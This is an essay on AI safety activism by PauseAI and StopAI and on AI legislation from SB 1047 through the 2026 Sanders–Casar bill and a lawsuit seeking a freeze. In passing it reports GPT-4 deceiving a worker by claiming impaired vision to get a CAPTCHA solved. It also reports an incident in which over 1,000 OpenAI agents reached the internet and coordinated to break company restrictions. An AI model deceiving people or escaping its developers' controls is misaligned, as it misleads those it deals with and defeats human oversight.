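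In its analysis *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have made developers take safety precautions before training a large model, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the model down. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed some of their recommendations. Legislators then weakened SB 53 further by dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

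A more demanding proposal therefore did make SB 53 look moderate, but it came from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. He also called his bills moderate without StopAI's help. Fortune (2024) quoted him describing SB 1047 as "a reasonable, light-touch bill" two months before StopAI's sit-in at OpenAI that October. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, 2025) promoted SB 53 by citing the governor's experts and a bipartisan vote.

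The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig also supported SB 1047, calling it the "bare minimum". They wrote that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more rules than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, according to *The brewing storm over California's AI bill* (Albergotti, 2024).

One prominent opponent of SB 1047 linked the bill to a halt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Pause AI … legislation", a joke about the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The connection was real, since the institute supported the bill and later funded PauseAI. But OpenAI made a more ordinary objection, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that companies would leave California.

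Support in the state Senate and changes to the text explain SB 53's success better than Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike does. By 11 September 2025, Anthropic supported the bill and Reichstadter was on the eleventh day of his strike outside its offices. A transparency law may have looked attractive beside a demand to stop work altogether, but the Senate had already passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and amendments had removed several things that developers disliked.

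### New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act also emphasised how little it required. In a press release on the New York State Senate website, they said it would require the largest AI companies to adopt "basic safety and security protocols". Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the sponsor Alex Bores for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, called it roughly the least burdensome regulation that legislators could realistically pass and noted that it largely matched what the companies had already promised to do.

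Labenz also hoped that minimum standards would help prevent a crisis in which lawmakers made "knee jerk" decisions. This comes close to presenting the bill as the sensible alternative to a halt, but the danger Labenz described was an overreaction to some future disaster and did not involve protesters.

Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out to defeat Bores when he ran for Congress. Newsio (2025) reported that the fund claimed bills like RAISE threatened American competitiveness, economic growth and national security.

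The fund had an obvious chance to link Bores to StopAI, since Brockman's company had locked down its offices in November 2025 over the threat attributed to Sam Kirchner. Early in 2026 the fund instead spent $1 million on an advertisement about Bores's past work for Palantir, a data analysis company, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). One of his supporters argued online that the fund avoided mentioning AI safety because its own position was so unpopular. If that is right, linking Bores to people who want to stop AI might have won him votes.

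Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but Bores lost his race. The New Republic reported fears that his defeat would make other politicians more reluctant to regulate AI. They had much more reason to worry about a fund that had raised more than $125 million than about voters associating them with StopAI.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries more about experts' reputations than about the fate of any one bill. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". Few people know the arguments for AI safety well, so most will judge the field by its most visible members. Opponents can then blame the experts for the protesters' mistakes, especially if the same donors fund both.

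Leicht thinks embarrassing associations have hurt AI safety before, though with rich donors rather than protesters. The field's reputation suffered after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and major donor to effective altruist causes. Leicht also reported that senior officials in the Trump administration were watching who funded AI safety work and dismissing advice they could trace to the large donors.

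Leicht also objects that a mass movement can't easily change its demands, while experts keep revising their views about which policies would reduce the danger. He wrote that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10^25 operations, would already have an unworkable demand. PauseAI and StopAI have both used those thresholds. SB 53's threshold is higher, at 10^26 operations, and from 2027 a state department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year.

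Leicht also expects worries about jobs, the environment and big companies to take over the movement, because they are easier to campaign on than loss of control. And he fears that organised campaigning will make genuine public concern look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from a federal bill, after opposition that appeared spontaneous. PauseAI's volunteers had campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht thought their contribution "paled dramatically" beside the effort led by Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. On this account, PauseAI was too small to harm the campaign.

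Leicht would prefer narrow groups that campaign on specific issues. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that was among SB 53's sponsors.

### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

Mainstream organisations have sometimes acted on the same worry. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had backed SB 1047, parted with John Sherman, host of the podcast *For Humanity*, after criticism of his past public remarks. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had said as a guest on the podcast that PauseAI's protests were often small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

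The case supports only part of Leicht's argument. It suggests that a respected organisation thought an outspoken campaigner could damage its reputation. But the Center was protecting itself from statements by someone it had chosen to work with, and it could end that relationship. It cannot do the same with StopAI, whose members never worked for it.

### Does outside pressure help everyone?

Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, told Transformer that radicals can draw attention to a subject so that "all boats rise", as she believes Insulate Britain did for home insulation. She also said that violence can make the whole movement feel tarnished.

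Rogers and Leicht disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as clearly distinct. He doubts that people will see AI safety groups that way, because the field's own donors and organisations would be building the movement. His worry is reasonable for PauseAI, whose largest funder also supports ordinary regulation. It applies less to StopAI, which has publicly attacked the AI safety field.

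Working quietly with officials also has weaknesses. President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Policies won this way can disappear when the officials change, unless voters are willing to defend them.

Public attention probably helps ordinary regulation more than looking moderate beside radicals does. Labenz noted in 2025 that large majorities in both American parties already wanted more regulation of AI, but that few people made it a priority. Bores said his constituents would probably not put AI near the top of their concerns, though many called themselves "terrified" once he raised it. A bill like RAISE already seemed reasonable to them, but more people needed to care whether it passed.

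PauseAI believes it can supply those people. Da Rui and Fournes described its supporters as "net positive for any serious safety policy, not just a pause", and argued that organised voters change what politicians can risk doing. The best example of PauseAI trying this in Congress is the moratorium campaign, which its side won. But Bannon had far more influence than PauseAI over the Republican senators whose votes decided the outcome.

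### How a halt became a mainstream demand in 2026

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. The pause is a version of PauseAI's demand, and the ban is the short version of StopAI's. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

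The bill's penalties are severe. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence abroad.

The proposed superintelligence ban might even cover some existing AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill would ban systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans. The California committee's analysis of SB 53 described a test in which GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision to get a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. A strict regulator could therefore apply the ban very widely. But Casar said the bill would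 not pause all AI, so the sponsors evidently want something much narrower than StopAI's full proposal.

Some people inside the AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thought the current path would most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity". ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, accepted that AI raised real questions but called banning advances in it "a profound mistake".

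The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, took a position between the two. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He praised a bold demand and offered something milder, as one would expect a moderate to do with a radical flank. But the demand came from a senator, and Steinhauser was comparing himself with Congress rather than with protesters.

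Seven weeks later, on 12 November, the Alliance joined the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Heat Initiative in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

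Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) explained that the freeze would last until safeguards and public accountability were in place. The Alliance had not asked for a permanent ban, so it can deny that it contradicted itself. Even so, it had just called for a measured approach and now thought it could request a freeze without looking extreme.

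| Proposal | What it would do to AI development |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Let it continue, but make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Lawsuit of November 2026 | Stop five companies from building new models until safeguards exist |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause advanced AI until federal rules exist, and ban superintelligence permanently |
| PauseAI | Halt training of the most powerful models worldwide until they are safe and under democratic control |
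| StopAI's full proposal | Ban AGI permanently and destroy existing models at or above GPT-4's level |

Public opinion made such demands less risky. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Many of the 64% might still oppose a freeze, because it is easier to say AI is developing too fast than to accept what would be lost by stopping it. But a politician who proposed to slow AI down could expect most voters to share the concern.

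On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had chosen to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. This was a very small step towards PauseAI's goal, but it showed that a leading company could put off a major training run while its rivals carried on.

### Does anyone credit PauseAI or StopAI?

The people who moved towards a halt did not credit either group when they explained their decisions. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they cited an incident, made public in July, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. The sponsors also reminded OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that each had promised to stop or delay its work if its technology became too dangerous.

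According to Swenson, the nonprofits made a similar case in their lawsuit, citing cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, along with the companies' admissions that AI might one day destroy humanity. A judge or senator would find those admissions harder to dismiss than a prediction of disaster from StopAI, because they come from the companies that make the product.

Politicians might also have reasons to keep quiet about activists who influenced them. Few senators would want to thank a group whose co-founder was accused of threatening OpenAI's staff. PauseAI US's meetings in Congress may have helped Sanders and Casar, but no public evidence connects the meetings to the bill.

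ControlAI, another campaign group, reached far more people than StopAI did by paying popular YouTube creators to make videos about the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one collaboration drew 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science series *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total. People apparently listened to presenters they already knew, and neither ControlAI nor StopAI had such presenters of its own.

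Many Americans were also turning against AI for local reasons. Cappelletti cited a poll in which 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Sanders and Bannon, who agree on very little, both oppose the spread of data centres. Someone who dislikes a nearby data centre may welcome a pause without having thought about superintelligence.

This partly confirms Leicht's prediction that other causes would take over. Sanders presented his bill as a fight against "Big Tech oligarchs" as well as a defence against extinction. But so far, combining these causes has brought new allies to the demand for a halt. Leicht's warning about reputations looks weaker after a year in which established nonprofits moved closer to PauseAI's position, although they might have moved sooner if nobody had thrown a firebomb at Sam Altman's home.

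### What is still radical about StopAI?

In November 2025 Transformer called StopAI "the most radical of the groups" protesting over AI. A year later, StopAI's short demand, a permanent ban on superintelligence, was in a bill before Congress. Its full proposal remains extreme because it includes destroying the chatbots people already use, which no legislator is proposing. But on the short demand alone, StopAI now stands out mainly for its willingness to break the law.

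StopAI is not alone in staging disruptive protests. The students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 were at least as disruptive as StopAI's blockaders. Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic that winter was legal, but it repeated the most dramatic protest by a StopAI founder. StopAI will therefore share the credit with other protesters if office occupations lead legislators to see regulators as the reasonable side, and share the blame if the protests put legislators off.

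StopAI's influence could still grow. As a halt comes to seem more normal, StopAI looks more like a group with a familiar goal and unusual methods. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, that combination seemed to help moderates most.

The main comparison for ordinary regulation is now the bill from Sanders and Casar. It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and although Democrats won control in November, President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight. A transparency law looks mild beside the bill's 20-year prison sentences, and a cautious legislator can make that comparison without mentioning a protest group.

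The same comparison can also make moderate proposals look weak. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that the guidelines were voluntary and contrasted them with the "much broader and stronger" framework in the Sanders–Casar bill. In 2025 Wiener and Bores had to persuade their colleagues that requiring safety plans and incident reports was not excessive, and by the end of 2026 supporters of such rules also had to explain why they were enough.
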